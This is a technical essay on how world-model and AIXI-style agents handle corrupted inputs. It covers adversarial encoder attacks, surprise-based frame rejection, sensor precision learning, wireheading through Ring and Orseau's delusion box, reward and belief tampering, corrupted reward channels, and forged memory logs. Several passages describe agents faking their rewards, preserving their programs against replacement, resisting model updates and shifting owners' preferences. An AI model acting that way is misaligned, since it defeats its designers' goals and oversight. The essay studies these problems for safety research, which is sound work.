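An attacker can also choose what the agent believes. Rathbun, Nöther and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models*, made tiny changes to an image so that the encoder's output matched its output for a different situation. The agent then planned from the wrong starting point. They proved that a better transition model cannot fix this. If the encoder gives the same output for two situations in which the same action has different results, the transition model receives identical inputs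 and cannot predict both results correctly. Training the encoder to resist such changes significantly improved robustness in all four world models they tested.

The proof assumes that the transition model uses only the encoded frame. A Dreamer agent also has a summary of its past, which could reveal that the scene has changed impossibly fast, but some part of the agent would have to check for this.

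### Rejecting surprising frames

Zollicoffer and colleagues added such a check. They measure surprise by how far the estimate $q$, made with the new frame, diverges from the prediction $p$, made without it:

$$\text{surprise}=\sum_z q(z)\ln\frac{q(z)}{p(z)}$$

Suppose a self-driving car's model gives a 99 per cent chance that the road ahead is clear, and a new frame then raises the chance that something is in the way to 95 per cent. The surprise is 4.2. A frame that left the probabilities unchanged would have a surprise of zero.

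For a car with several sensors, the method compares the surprise from different sensor combinations and uses the one with the least. Training includes missing sensors so that a missing input is not itself surprising. In tests in CARLA, a driving simulator, up to five sensors failed in various ways, including glare and random noise, but at least one always stayed intact. The unmodified DreamerV3's scores often fell to near or below zero as failures accumulated, while the modified agent's scores fell much less.

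An agent with only one sensor can ignore suspicious frames and run on its own predictions until a frame passes the test. Zollicoffer and colleagues compared two ways of deciding which frames to reject, the surprise measure and an image classifier trained to recognise Gaussian noise (random errors in each pixel). They used a four-lane driving task with 75 per cent of frames corrupted. The classifier did better with Gaussian noise, with an average return of 572 against 242. With glare, which it had not seen in training, it averaged −578, against 100 for the surprise measure. The results varied widely between runs, but they illustrate how poorly a detector for one fault can handle another.

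Surprise alone can't distinguish a corrupted observation from an unexpected event. In the car example, it is 4.2 whether there is a child in the road or mud on the lens. If only one camera can see the child, a rule that minimises surprise could reject that camera because its picture contradicts the prediction. A stale picture of an empty road might match the prediction perfectly. Predictions can also be overconfident, which could make accurate frames look suspicious. *STORI* (2025) found that DreamerV3 and another world-model agent, STORM, underestimated the variability of their environments by a factor of 300.

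One of the five attacks in *ARB4WM* made frames conflict with predictions to maximise this same measure of surprise, but it was the most damaging in only 4 of the 80 combinations of agent and task. Attacks on the critic's value estimates were the most damaging in 32. An attacker may therefore be able to do great harm without causing much surprise.

Relying on predictions is also risky because they drift from reality. *Agentic LinkDreamer* (2026) describes a car that receives other vehicles' sensor data over an unreliable radio link. When data is missing, the car can use the model's prediction, old data or its own sensors, or it can request an update. Its choice depends partly on how uncertain the prediction is, so doubt about a prediction can lead the car to gather more information.

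### Estimating a sensor's reliability during use

A deployed Dreamer agent normally keeps the networks it had at the end of training. Other designs keep estimating how noisy each sensor is and adjust that sensor's influence to match.

Suppose a robot predicts that its elbow is at 10 degrees, but the joint sensor reads 14. Engineers often combine the two figures by weighting each by its precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of its error. If both variances are 1, the robot's estimate is 12 degrees, but if the sensor's variance is 9 and the prediction's is still 1, the estimate is 10.4. The robot can estimate the sensor's variance from recent gaps between its predictions and its readings. When the errors are independent, the average squared gap equals the sum of the two variances, so an average of 10 and a prediction variance of 1 imply a sensor variance of 9.

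Active inference is a theory from neuroscience that some roboticists use to design controllers. An active inference agent updates its beliefs and chooses its actions to reduce its prediction errors, and it gives more weight to errors from sensors that are assigned a higher precision. In *Fault-tolerant Control of Robot Manipulators with Sensory Faults using Unbiased Active Inference* (2021), a simulated arm's joint sensors failed after eight seconds. With fixed precisions, the arm averaged the false readings with those of a working camera and stopped in the wrong position. When the controller detected the fault and set the precision of the joint sensors to zero, the arm reached its target.

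That controller makes a yes-or-no decision about each sensor. In *Towards Stochastic Fault-tolerant Control using Precision Learning and Active Inference*, Baioumy, Pezzato and colleagues (2021) instead let the arm learn each sensor's precision as it moves, so a failing sensor gradually loses influence.

This comes much closer to doubting a sensor than anything in DreamerV3, because the agent can revise a quantity, precision, that represents the sensor's health. But precision describes only the size of the errors. If a sensor always read 4 degrees too high, a robot that only lowered the sensor's precision would throw away readings it could have corrected by subtracting 4. Large prediction errors can also have causes other than a faulty sensor, such as something bumping the arm. *Active Inference in Robotics and Artificial Agents* (2021) warns that in the standard version of active inference,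 a new goal can increase prediction errors even when every sensor works. The "unbiased" controller avoids that particular confusion.

### Doubt about imagined futures

*Lucid Dreaming for World Models* (Wen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) adds a signal called doubt to four world models, including DreamerV3. Doubt measures how little experience supports a prediction. The probabilities alone do not show this, as with the two robots that had counted 10 and 100 pictures from dirty rooms.

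For each possible value $i$ of a latent variable, their transition model produces an amount of evidence $e_i$. If $S$ is the total evidence, $K$ the number of possible values and $W$ a constant, the doubt $u$ and the predicted probabilities are

$$u=\frac{W}{W+S},\qquad P_i=(1-u)\frac{e_i}{S}+\frac{u}{K}$$

Suppose $W$ is 2 and an agent has tried an action eight times in one situation. The three possible outcomes occurred six, two and zero times. If the evidence equals these counts, the doubt is 0.2 and the predicted probabilities are 0.67, 0.27 and 0.07. For an action the agent has never tried in that situation, the doubt is 1. An ordinary DreamerV3 in effect fixes the doubt at 0.01, as if 198 observations supported every prediction.

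A neural network does not keep such counts, so Wen and colleagues add a penalty during training that pushes the evidence towards zero. The evidence stays high only where fitting real experience requires it. When the agent imagines a future, it multiplies its trust in each step, which is roughly one minus the doubt. Two steps with a doubt of 0.4 each reduce its trust in all later steps to 0.37. The agent then learns less from the imagined rewards in those later steps and relies more on the critic.

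To test the signal, Wen and colleagues trained agents in a maze with one room sealed off, then opened the room. The table gives the chance that a signal is higher for a random frame of the new room than for a random familiar frame. A useless signal would score 0.5.

| World model | Doubt | Surprise | Ensemble of transition models |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 0.77 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| R2-Dreamer | 0.83 | 0.52 | 0.33 |
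| EMERALD | 0.96 | 0.27 | 0.83 |
| OC-STORM | 0.82 | 0.37 | 0.59 |

An ensemble measures uncertainty by how much several models disagree. On DreamerV3, even three separately trained models scored only 0.21, meaning they disagreed less about the new room than about the rest of the maze. The room had the same kind of walls as the others, and the models made confident predictions about it. The surprise column uses Zollicoffer and colleagues' measure. Its low scores are not necessarily a flaw in their method, because an agent looking for broken cameras should not reject accurate pictures of a new room.

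Another test replaced the actions in imagined futures with random ones. On DreamerV3, doubt rose by 30 per cent in a walking task and 133 per cent in a running task. Dropout estimates uncertainty by randomly switching off parts of the network, and here it needed 20 passes through the network. Its estimate rose by 2 per cent in the walking task and 4 per cent in the running task, while an ensemble's rose by 4 per cent in both. Doubt had the largest relative increase in all 16 combinations of model and task, though sometimes by a smaller margin. In the walking task with OC-STORM, it rose 5.6-fold, against 4.4-fold for dropout and 4.2-fold for an ensemble. Measuring relative increases favours signals that start close to zero, so this test is weaker evidence than the maze.

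Acting on doubt also helped. Wen and colleagues repainted the far half of a dead end and sent in the same agent twice. The agent took 362 steps to reach its goal when it ignored its doubt, and 190 when it turned round whenever its doubt stayed high for three frames, but this was a single pair of runs. A larger test used Crafter, a survival game, where the agent compared eight imagined futures at every step. Over 50 runs of 1,000 steps, weighting these futures by trust reduced deaths from 4.08 to 3.80 per 1,000 steps, a modest improvement of 7 per cent.

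All of this doubt is about the model's predictions, and it does not indicate whether a frame the agent has received is true. When a frame arrives, the model adds the frame's evidence to the evidence it already had, so at that moment doubt can only fall or stay the same. A frame that contradicts the prediction reduces doubt as much as one that confirms it, if both add the same amount of evidence. In the example with outcomes of six, two and zero, four more units of evidence lower the doubt from 0.2 to 0.14, whether they support the most common outcome or the one that has never occurred. In the second case, the probability of the outcome that has never occurred also rises from 0.07 to 0.33.

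The signal has some indirect bearing on received data. A frame that supplies little evidence barely changes the estimate, so the model can learn to discount uninformative pictures. Strange frames can also put the agent in an unfamiliar latent state, which raises its uncertainty about what comes next. This happened in a repainted room and at nightfall in Crafter. A camera with a colour fault might produce much the same pictures as a repainted room and raise uncertainty in the same way. Turning round got the agent out of the repainted dead end, but it would not help with a faulty camera, which turns with the robot. If the camera froze on a familiar corridor, uncertainty might not rise at all.

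## Whether the agent's goal refers to its inputs or to the world

An agent can correctly suspect that its camera is unreliable and still do nothing about it. A simple explanation is that doubt about an input changes what an agent does only if its goal depends on the state of the world, not just on the input.

Suppose the cleaning robot sees a clean room. There is a 10 per cent chance that a photograph of the clean room is covering the lens and the room is dirty; otherwise the room is clean. The robot loses 20 points if it stops while the room is dirty. It loses 1 point if it checks the lens, but it can then always fix any problem it finds.

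If the robot's score depends on the room, stopping loses 2 points on average, so the robot checks. More generally, if $p$ is the chance that the lens is covered and the room is dirty, stopping loses $20p$ points on average, which is more than a check loses whenever $p$ is above 5 per cent. If the score depends on the image instead, stopping loses nothing whatever $p$ is, so the robot would stop even if it were 99 per cent sure that the room was dirty. The two robots have the same world model and the same doubt, and differ only in what their goals refer to.

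The image-scored robot might cover the lens itself. If it could see that the room was dirty, and it lost 3 points for cleaning but only 1 for taping a photograph of a clean room over the lens, taping would give it the better score.

### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau asked which kinds of agent would take a shortcut like this if they had a delusion box, a stand-in for any means of altering their own inputs. Each of the agent's actions both acts on its surroundings and supplies a program that determines how the box converts incoming observations. At first the box passes everything through unchanged. The agent does not know in advance that the box exists, but Ring and Orseau assume that it explores enough to become as confident that it does as their arguments require.

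They compared four agents modelled on AIXI, which differ in what gives them utility and in how they value the future.

| Agent | What gives it utility | How it uses the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The reward in each percept, between 0 and 1 | To produce a reward of 1 at every step |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that satisfy a fixed goal, the sooner the better | To produce the shortest sequence that satisfies the goal |
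| Prediction-seeking | Each correct prediction of its next input | To produce a sequence that is easy to predict |
| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out as many environments as possible by some distant date | Not consistently |

For the reward-seeking agent, let $P$ be its probability that the box exists and $r$ the average reward it expects if there is a box and it leaves the box alone. Using the box is worth at least $P$ per step, counting nothing for the case where there is no box. Leaving it alone is worth at most $Pr+(1-P)$, which assumes that a world without a box would pay the full reward of 1. The agent will therefore use the box once

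$$P>Pr+(1-P),\qquad\text{that is, once}\qquad P>\frac{1}{2-r}$$

The agent uses the box by the time the probability that the box exists passes two thirds if $r$ is 0.5, or 0.91 if $r$ is 0.9. The real threshold may be much lower, because both estimates are biased against using the box. If the agent lost nothing by trying to use a box that did not exist, any chance of a box would be enough.

The goal-seeking agent's utility halves with every step of delay. Suppose it needs 10 steps to reach its goal in its real surroundings, while the box could display a suitable sequence of observations in 3 steps. The box is then the better choice if the box's probability exceeds $2^{3-10}$, or 1 in 128.

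The argument about the prediction-seeking agent relies on how quickly it learns. Each wrong prediction eliminates at least half the remaining weight of its hypotheses, so it may make about 1,000 errors while learning an environment that starts with a weight of $2^{-1000}$. If all environments with a delusion box have a combined weight of one in a million, about 20 errors are enough to convince the agent that it is in one of them. It can then make the box output a predictable sequence and avoid the remaining errors.

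The knowledge-seeking agent can't benefit in this way. It wrote the box's program, so it already knows what the box will output and can't use that output to rule out any more environments, as it could with observations from its surroundings.

Ring and Orseau present these results as "statements" supported by "arguments", not as theorems with full proofs. Their statement about the knowledge-seeking agent covers only a version that already knows which environment it is in, though they expect the learning version to behave similarly.

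The box doesn't fool any of these agents. A reward-seeking agent that has set its own reward to 1 can be certain that the number carries no information about its surroundings, but this makes no difference because the agent's utility is the number itself.

The knowledge-seeking agent is a counterexample to the simple explanation above. Its utility depends on its history of inputs, not on any particular state of the world, yet it has a reason to keep its inputs genuine, which also gives it some resistance to false memories. An input-based goal therefore leads to self-delusion only when fake inputs would satisfy it. But Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, points out that this agent's utility function is very specialised. The agent is of little use, for example, to a designer who wants a clean room, because it finds a dirty room just as informative.

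### When an input-scored agent needs the truth

The state of the world today can also affect the agent's input tomorrow. Suppose the photograph will fall off the lens overnight, and the robot scored on the image will lose 20 points if the camera then shows a dirty room. That robot now has the same reason to check as the robot scored on the room, unless it has an easier way to keep the dirt out of the picture.

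Ring and Orseau found a more general reason when they let the environment rewrite the agent's program. In their simplest case, the only possible replacement is a program that makes the box output a reward of zero from then on. The reward-seeking agent can give itself the maximum reward for as long as its original program survives, so its best plan is the same as that of an agent whose only goal is to preserve its program. To carry out that plan, it needs accurate information about threats. It can still get this information while using the box, because it has to fake only the reward and can leave the rest of each percept unchanged.

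The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to use the box to fake their observations, so they cannot see danger while using it. Ring and Orseau suggest that the goal-seeking agent might first seek safety, for example by hiding or eliminating threats, and then use the box.

An input-scored agent can therefore act on its doubts, but only for the sake of its future inputs. The image-scored robot might investigate whether its owner is about to switch it off, while ignoring dirt that the owner will never find. Anyone who controls the source of the agent's inputs also has some influence over it.

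### Goals defined on histories

Daniel Dewey proposed in 2011 that an agent should apply a utility function to its whole interaction history instead of maximising a reward signal it receives. He called this observation-utility maximisation. Such an agent gains nothing by forging a reward signal, because its utility function does not use one.

The function can still be vulnerable to forged observations. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent, for example, uses the box to satisfy a fixed function of its observations. If the function also depends on the agent's actions, it can assign different values to a clean picture depending on whether the agent cleaned or taped a photograph over the lens.

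In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Everitt, Hutter and colleagues show that if some deterministic policy reliably performs the task, a function of the history can always prevent this kind of tampering. The function rewards the agent only while its history matches that policy. They admit that this is impractical, since a designer who could write down the policy would usually find it easier to program the agent to follow it. A useful function would have to recognise success achieved in ways the designer had not foreseen.

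Dewey also allowed the agent to be unsure which utility function is right. The agent keeps a pool of candidates and gives each a probability based on its observations. But an agent that cannot forge its utility directly may be able to shift the evidence towards utility functions that are easier to satisfy, as *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes. For example, a robot might arrange to receive only instructions that suggest its owner likes dusty rooms. To prevent this, Everitt and colleagues propose learning processes whose expected result is the same whatever the agent does. Even then, the agent may have an incentive to learn faster by undesirable means, such as interrogating its owner.

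### Goals defined on a model of the world

Hibbard's solution is for the agent to infer a model of its environment first and then calculate utility from the states in that model. If $h$ is the agent's history of actions and observations, $q$ its most probable model and $z$ a possible history of the model's hidden states, the utility is

$$u(h)=\sum_z P(z\mid h,q)\,u_q(h,z)$$

With the covered camera, the expected utility of stopping is $0.9\times0+0.1\times(-20)=-2$, even though the picture shows a clean room. If the robot sees a dirty room and tapes a photograph over the lens, its history includes the taping, so the model still represents the room as dirty and the utility of stopping is −20.

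In one of Hibbard's examples, the environment randomly resets a true-or-false variable every fourth step and keeps it unchanged in between. The agent earns 1 point each time it correctly predicts the variable's next value. If it observes the variable, it is right on three steps out of four and has an even chance on the other, so it averages 0.875 points per step. If it replaces its observations with fake ones, it loses track of the variable and averages 0.5. The agent therefore chooses not to fake its observations.

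In another example, the agent's utility depends on a variable that it never observes and has to infer from two others. Each step brings a 1 per cent chance of a random change, so old observations become less and less useful, and the agent again does better with genuine observations.

These examples do not prove that every agent of this kind avoids self-delusion, as Hibbard acknowledges. They also depend on the agent's need for fresh information. In a deterministic world that the agent has learned to predict perfectly, genuine observations have no further value, and it would lose nothing by faking them. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* gives a broader argument for utility functions that depend on the inner state of the world and ignore any delusion. Since the delusion does not enter into such a function, the agent cannot increase its utility by deluding itself. (Hibbard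 told its authors that he considers his own proposal different in spirit.)

The designers still have to tell the agent which part of its model the goal refers to. They write the goal before the agent has learned the model, so Hibbard has them supply a specification, such as a description or a set of photographs, which the agent later matches to something in the model. In his example, utility is 1 when a man named John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise, so the agent has to find both John Smith and his health in its model. The specification may match nothing or several things.

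Even if a reward function correctly interprets a model's representation at first, further training may change what that representation means. Everitt and colleagues imagine a model that represents 90 per cent confidence in one of two states as (0.9, 0.1). After more training, it might represent the same confidence as (0.1, 0.9). If the reward function uses the first number, the agent's preferences are now reversed, although nothing in the world has changed. An agent like DreamerV3 would face this difficulty in practice if its reward referred to one of its latent variables, because an update might change what that variable represents.

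The training objective also affects what the model represents. Training a model only to predict observations gives it no incentive to represent dirt that no future observation could reveal. If a photograph covered the robot's lens throughout training, and the robot had no other way to detect dirt, its belief state might not represent the condition of the room. In that case, a reward function computed from the belief state could not take the room's condition into account.

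### Tampering with inputs and beliefs

Everitt and colleagues analyse these incentives with causal influence diagrams, in which arrows show what can affect what. An agent can have an incentive to change something only if a path of arrows runs from one of its actions, through that thing, to its reward. Even when such a path exists, the agent may not have the incentive.

An example of input tampering is a small grid world where the reward depends on how many diamonds appear in the agent's latest view of a goal area. By stepping on a particular tile, the agent can stick a picture of a diamond onto its lens. It sees four squares at a time, so it gets the highest reward by sticking on four diamonds and then going to the goal area. The agent's action changes the lens, which changes the observation, which in turn changes the reward.

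In this example, the agent uses the same observations to plan and to earn rewards, so fake diamonds also deprive it of information. Everitt and colleagues point out that this discourages some tampering. If the reward function had its own camera, the agent could corrupt that camera and keep its own view accurate.

Calculating the reward from the agent's beliefs removes the usual incentive to corrupt its observations. In *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents* (2019), Majha, Sarkar and Zagami discuss a cleaning robot that loses points whenever it sees dirt and can avoid the penalty by closing its eyes. If its reward depends on what it believes about the room, closing its eyes no longer helps, because the robot has no reason to believe the dirt is gone. But the belief may be a number in the robot's memory, and the rule that updates it may be a program the robot can edit. The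 robot could set the number to the value for "clean" or change the program so that it treats everything as evidence that the room is clean.

Majha and colleagues built small grid worlds in which an agent could tamper with its reward or its observations. Agents that planned far enough ahead consistently did so, while more limited ones sometimes missed the opportunity. Majha and colleagues did not test tampering with beliefs, and they say it is unclear whether an agent with a proper Bayesian update rule would have any incentive to tamper with its own.

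Whether an agent gains by editing its beliefs depends on how it evaluates the future. Suppose a robot knows the room is dirty, and it loses 3 points for cleaning the room, 1 for editing its belief, and 20 for a dirty room. If it maximises the score calculated from its future beliefs, it expects to lose 1 point by editing and 3 by cleaning, so it edits. If it instead uses its present model to predict the condition of the room, it expects to lose 21 points by editing, because the room will still be dirty, so it cleans.

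Everitt and colleagues adopt the second approach, in which the agent judges every possible future with its current predictive model. If the agent also accounts for how a different model would change its later actions, it may have an incentive to preserve its current model, and could resist training that would improve it. If it plans as though it will use its current model to choose all its future actions, it has no incentive to change or preserve the model. It will then allow updates, but has no reason to protect the model from accidental damage. These results assume that the reward function stays fixed and that the model affects the world only through the agent's actions.

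An agent that never tampers with its beliefs can still exploit a reward function that depends on them in the wrong way. Suppose the robot earns 1 point whenever its belief that the room is clean is at least 0.95, and that belief is now 0.96. If it stops, it is certain to get the point. A decisive check would have a 4 per cent chance of revealing dirt and losing it the point, so the robot does better not to check. Hibbard's formula does not create this incentive, because it averages over the possible states and gives no bonus for confidence.

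An agent can also find a shortcut to a goal about the world. If the robot's goal is for its owner to be satisfied, lowering the owner's standards might be easier than cleaning. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015), Hibbard discusses this problem as corruption of the reward generator and proposes judging outcomes at one time by the values that people hold at another. For example, the robot could be judged by the standards its owner had before it arrived.

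### Rewards as evidence

A designer could also keep the reward signal and have the agent treat it as a reading that may be false. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, study this with the corrupt-reward Markov decision process. Each state $s$ has a true reward $\dot R(s)$ between 0 and 1, and a corruption function $C_s$ turns this into the reward that the agent observes:

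$$\hat R(s)=C_s(\dot R(s))$$

In one example, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading. The corruption function for the shower turns every true reward into an observed reward of 1, and elsewhere it might leave rewards unchanged. The robot always knows where it is, but not which readings are false. The measure of failure is regret, which is how much less true reward an agent gets than one that knew the environment from the start.

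If any pattern of corruption is possible, the robot can't learn what to do. Suppose it observes a reward of 1 in the shower and 0 when it bakes a cake. These readings may be accurate or exactly reversed, and the robot's experience would be the same either way. If it spends a share $x$ of its time in the shower, its average regret is $1-x$ if the readings are accurate and $x$ if they are reversed, so in one of these cases it misses at least half of the available reward.

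Everitt and colleagues' impossibility theorem generalises this. Every environment has a mirror image in which each true reward $r$ becomes $1-r$ and the corruption hides the difference from the agent. Every agent's worst-case regret is therefore at least half that of the worst possible agent.

An agent can do almost as badly as possible even if its goal refers to the true reward and it knows that readings can be false. Such an agent maximises the true reward it expects and uses the observed reward only as evidence. It can fail this way even if the problem is made much easier by assuming that the number of corrupt states is limited, that the agent can reach any state and stay there, and that high rewards are common. If 25 states might be corrupt and only two are, its average regret can reach 0.96 per step out of a maximum of 1.

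This happens because the agent explores, finds the state whose reading seems the best evidence of a high true reward, and stays there. If that state is corrupt, nothing the agent observes will reveal it. The theorem concerns the worst case. On average over the environments the agent considers possible, weighted by its prior, no other policy would do better. But the theorem shows that a goal about the world doesn't make doubt useful unless the agent also has some way to find out which readings are false.

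### What independent sources restore

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns about a state's reward only while it is in that state. If a robot stands in a shower that may have broken its reward sensor, its only evidence about the shower's reward comes from that sensor. Everitt and colleagues therefore consider "decoupled" feedback, in which an agent in one state can learn about the reward of another. For example, a robot in the kitchen could ask someone whether standing in the shower is a good idea.

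Suppose two states each have a true reward of 0 or 1, and at most one of them corrupts what the agent observes there. An ordinary agent sees a reward of 0 in the first state and 1 in the second. The true rewards could be 0 and 1, 0 and 0, or 1 and 1, since one of the readings might be false. With decoupled feedback, the agent can learn about both rewards from each state. If it receives the report "0 and 1" in both states, the report must be true, because otherwise both states would have to be corrupt.

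More generally, suppose at most $q$ states are corrupt. The agent can learn every true reward if it can observe each one either from a state known to be safe or from more than $2q$ states. With two corrupt states, five states are enough, because at least three must be accurate, and those three form a majority. Under these conditions, the average regret per step of the agent that treats rewards as evidence approaches zero in the long run.

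The vote is reliable only if the limit on corrupt states is correct. As with the two sensors that shared a cable, a single fault could affect most of the observers at once, and the false answer would then win the vote.

Everitt and colleagues think that stories about human values could meet the conditions, because an agent can hear a story about any state in many places. Careful human evaluations could meet them too, if the agent receives them in a laboratory known to be safe. Learning from a person's actions is a borderline case, because the agent mostly learns about states that the person can reach from where the agent is watching. If the agent misperceives the person's actions in one place and has no other evidence, it may wrongly conclude that the person wants to stay there.

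When no independent evidence is available, an agent can limit the damage from corrupt rewards by optimising less. A quantilising agent explores, lists the states with observed rewards above some threshold, and picks one at random. If at most 0.1 per cent of states are corrupt and high rewards are common, the agent is unlikely to pick a corrupt state, even though it never finds out which ones are corrupt. Its average regret is then at most about 0.06.

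Everitt and colleagues tested this in a small grid world with one corrupt tile, which displayed a reward of 1 but was worth 0. With four good tiles worth 0.9 each, a standard Q-learning agent averaged a true reward of 0.009, because it spent nearly all its time on the corrupt tile. Quantilising agents averaged between 0.67 and 0.77, depending on the threshold. With only one good tile, their averages fell to between 0.05 and 0.38. Results also varied widely between runs, as expected when an agent makes a random choice and stays with it.

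These results do not cover the delusion box, because they assume that the agent's actions cannot change how a state corrupts its reward. They also assume that the agent always knows which state it is in. Everitt and colleagues leave open how to extend the results to cases where these assumptions fail. The majority vote also depends on the agent's memory, because the agent collects the votes at different times. If something altered its record of three of the five reports, it could count the votes correctly and still reach the wrong answer.

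## Memory that the environment can rewrite

Computer memory is physical, and a fault, an accident or an intruder can change it. *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (Denis, Di Pietro and Schmidhuber, 2026) notes that self-hosted agents read and write their own memory files, so corrupting those files can compromise the agent.

Orseau and Ring studied this problem in *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* (2012), a year after their paper on the delusion box. In their setting, the environment supplies a complete log at every step, and that log becomes the agent's memory. It may be the old log with one new entry, as with ordinary memory, or something else. They start with AIXI-type agents, which treat whatever log they are given as the true history. Orseau and Ring also assume that the environment cannot change the agent's program.

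### Comparing the log with the agent's own choices

Orseau and Ring call a log true if it has one entry for every step the agent has taken and if each version extends the previous one. They call any other log counterfeit.

An agent can sometimes prove that its log is counterfeit (Orseau and Ring, Theorem 1). A deterministic agent always makes the same choice from the same log, so it can work out what it would have done after each recorded observation and compare that with the recorded action. Suppose the cleaning robot's program makes it clean whenever the last picture showed dirt, and wait otherwise. If the log contains a picture of dirt followed by "waited", something has changed the log.

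The robot can't tell from the mismatch whether the picture or the action is wrong. A log that passes the test may also be false. For example, if an intruder changes the dirty picture to a clean one and "cleaned" to "waited", the log fits the program again. An agent of AIXI's type would not run the test unless its designers added it, because its formula gives it no reason to.

Theorem 2 shows that even a long log of complicated behaviour can be forged, because the environment needs to fake very little of it. The environment lets the log grow normally for, say, ten steps, then deletes the last five entries and changes the observation in the last remaining entry. Then it repeats the process. After about 100 steps, the log has only about 50 entries, and the environment has tampered with it ten times. But the agent really took every recorded action after seeing the entries before it. Changing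 the observation causes no mismatch either, because it is in the last entry and no recorded action responds to it yet.

The environment also receives the agent's reaction to the original observation and then to the substitute, much as a player can reload a saved game to try a different move. Orseau and Ring point out that the environment can collect more information about the agent this way than the agent can detect.

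### What a trustworthy clock adds

A clock that the environment cannot alter would expose this trick, because after 100 steps the log should have 100 entries. A forger would then have to supply a log of the right length, including actions the agent never took but would have chosen.

In this theory, the environments are computer programs and the ideal agents are uncomputable, so no environment can run a copy of the agent to see what it would have done. But an agent's behaviour can settle into a pattern that a program can reproduce. The forger's program then needs only a finite list of the agent's early actions and a rule for the later ones.

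Orseau and Ring argue that this happens with the prediction-seeking agent. In an environment that always shows it 0, or one that always shows it 1, the agent makes a limited number of wrong predictions and then behaves predictably. A third environment can show it zeros until that point, then replace its log with the one it would have had if it had seen only ones. The environment can switch the log back at the next step and keep alternating forever. Each log has the right length and contains only actions that the agent would have taken.

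The same argument applies to the reward-seeking agent, which stops exploring in some environments. More exploration may not help, because the agent still has to spend a growing share of its time on predictable behaviour to collect as much reward as possible, and a forger that can tell when this will happen can fake the log. Encryption is not a general solution, because the agent can encrypt its memory only if the environment gives it some means of writing there. In *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2013 interview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Orseau added that "security by obfuscation" can only delay someone who wants to hack a memory.

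The knowledge-seeking agent is harder to deceive. If a program could predict all its actions, two environments could respond identically to those actions and differ only in how they respond to an action the agent never takes. The agent would never learn which one it was in, which contradicts Orseau's earlier result that it eventually learns such differences. Orseau and Ring conclude that no program can keep predicting this agent forever, so an environment can make only finitely many changes to the agent's log that pass both the clock test and the comparison with its policy. That number can still be large, and detecting a forgery does not restore the true log.

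These claims about agents with clocks, like those about the delusion box, are argued but not proved. Orseau and Ring point out a gap in the argument for the knowledge-seeking agent. An environment might be able to transform the true log into a false one that also fits the agent's policy, without predicting anything. They can rule out one such transformation, swapping all the 0s and 1s, because the agent's first action is always the same. The argument also covers only deterministic environments. In the interview, Orseau said that this early knowledge-seeking agent may mistake noise for information and stare at a detuned television forever. An agent in that state would presumably be easy to predict.

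### Why an agent may have to act at random

Suppose a robot has to choose between two doors, and something resets its memory to the same state after every failed attempt. If the robot always makes the same choice from the same memory, it will try the same door forever, but if it tosses a coin each time, it will eventually get through.

Orseau and Ring use this idea to prove their Theorem 3. In the two-action case, the environment gives no reward at step 1 and sets the agent's memory to a fixed state, $m_0$. At step 2, it records which door the agent picks, gives no reward and restores $m_0$. From step 3 onwards, picking the same door earns no reward and restores $m_0$, while picking the other door earns a reward of 1 and sets the memory to a different state, $m_1$.

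A deterministic agent has the same memory at step 3 as at step 2, so it picks the same door, earns 0 and ends up with $m_0$ again. This repeats at every later step, so its average reward is 0 whatever its policy. An agent that tosses a fair coin picks the other door half the time. Over $n$ steps, its expected average reward is

$$\frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{n-2}{2}=\frac12-\frac1n$$

This is 0.4 after 10 steps and 0.49 after 100, and it approaches 1/2. (For an agent with $|A|$ actions, the paper prints a long-run average of $1/|A|$. But its environment rewards every action except one, so the figure should be $(|A|-1)/|A|$. The two agree when there are two actions.)

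The agent can do better than flipping a fair coin. Suppose it picks left with probability 0.9 when its memory is $m_0$, and always picks right when its memory is $m_1$. Nine times out of ten, the environment will have noted left as the losing door. In those cases, the randomness eventually leads the agent to pick right, which changes its memory to $m_1$ and gets it out of the loop. Its memory is then useful again, and it keeps picking right and earning 1. Including the cases where right is the losing door, its long-run average is about 0.95.

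The randomness has to come from outside the memory. If the robot calculates its coin tosses from a seed in that memory, restoring the memory also restores the seed, so the tosses repeat. In this environment, a trustworthy clock could replace the coin. A robot that picked left at odd steps and right at even steps would also average 1/2.

Orseau and Ring compare their result with game theory, where a player may need to randomise. But random action weakens the test for counterfeit logs. If the robot cleans only 90 per cent of the time when it sees dirt, a single dirty picture followed by "waited" no longer proves that the log is counterfeit. Ten in a row would still be very suspicious, since the chance of that is one in ten billion. But if the robot always tossed a fair coin, every sequence of actions would be equally likely, so the actions in its log could not reveal a counterfeit. Orseau and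 Ring leave open how an agent with a random policy could check its log.

### Planning for a memory that may be false

A modification-aware agent assumes from the start that its memory may be false. It doesn't know which step it is on or what it has done before. Orseau and Ring define the value of a policy $\pi$ for such an agent as

$$V^{\pi}=\sum_{\nu}\rho(\nu)\,V^{\pi}_{\nu}(\lambda)$$

$$V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h)=\sum_{a}\pi(a\mid m)\sum_{o}\nu(o\mid h,a)\,\bigl[\gamma_t\,u(o)+V^{\pi}_{\nu}(hao)\bigr]$$

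Here $\nu$ is a possible environment, $\rho(\nu)$ its prior weight, $h$ the true history up to step $t$, and $\lambda$ the empty history at the start. The environment responds based on $h$, but the agent acts based only on its current memory $m$. The environment's output $o$ becomes the next memory, $u$ is the utility of that output, and the discount $\gamma_t$ gives less weight to later steps. The first equation averages over environments, and the agent adopts the policy with the highest average.

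Because the agent picks a whole policy in advance, it already has a response to every memory it might find. But its utility depends on what the environment puts into its memory, so a forged record of a clean room can give it as much utility as a true one.

Orseau and Ring consider this definition uninformative, because it doesn't tell the agent how probable a particular memory is. To find that probability, they first leave out the agent's actions and treat each environment $q$ as a program that produces a fixed sequence of memories. The probability of memory $m$ is then

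$$\rho^*(m)=\sum_q w_q\,\frac{1}{\Gamma}\sum_{t:\,q_t=m}\gamma_t$$

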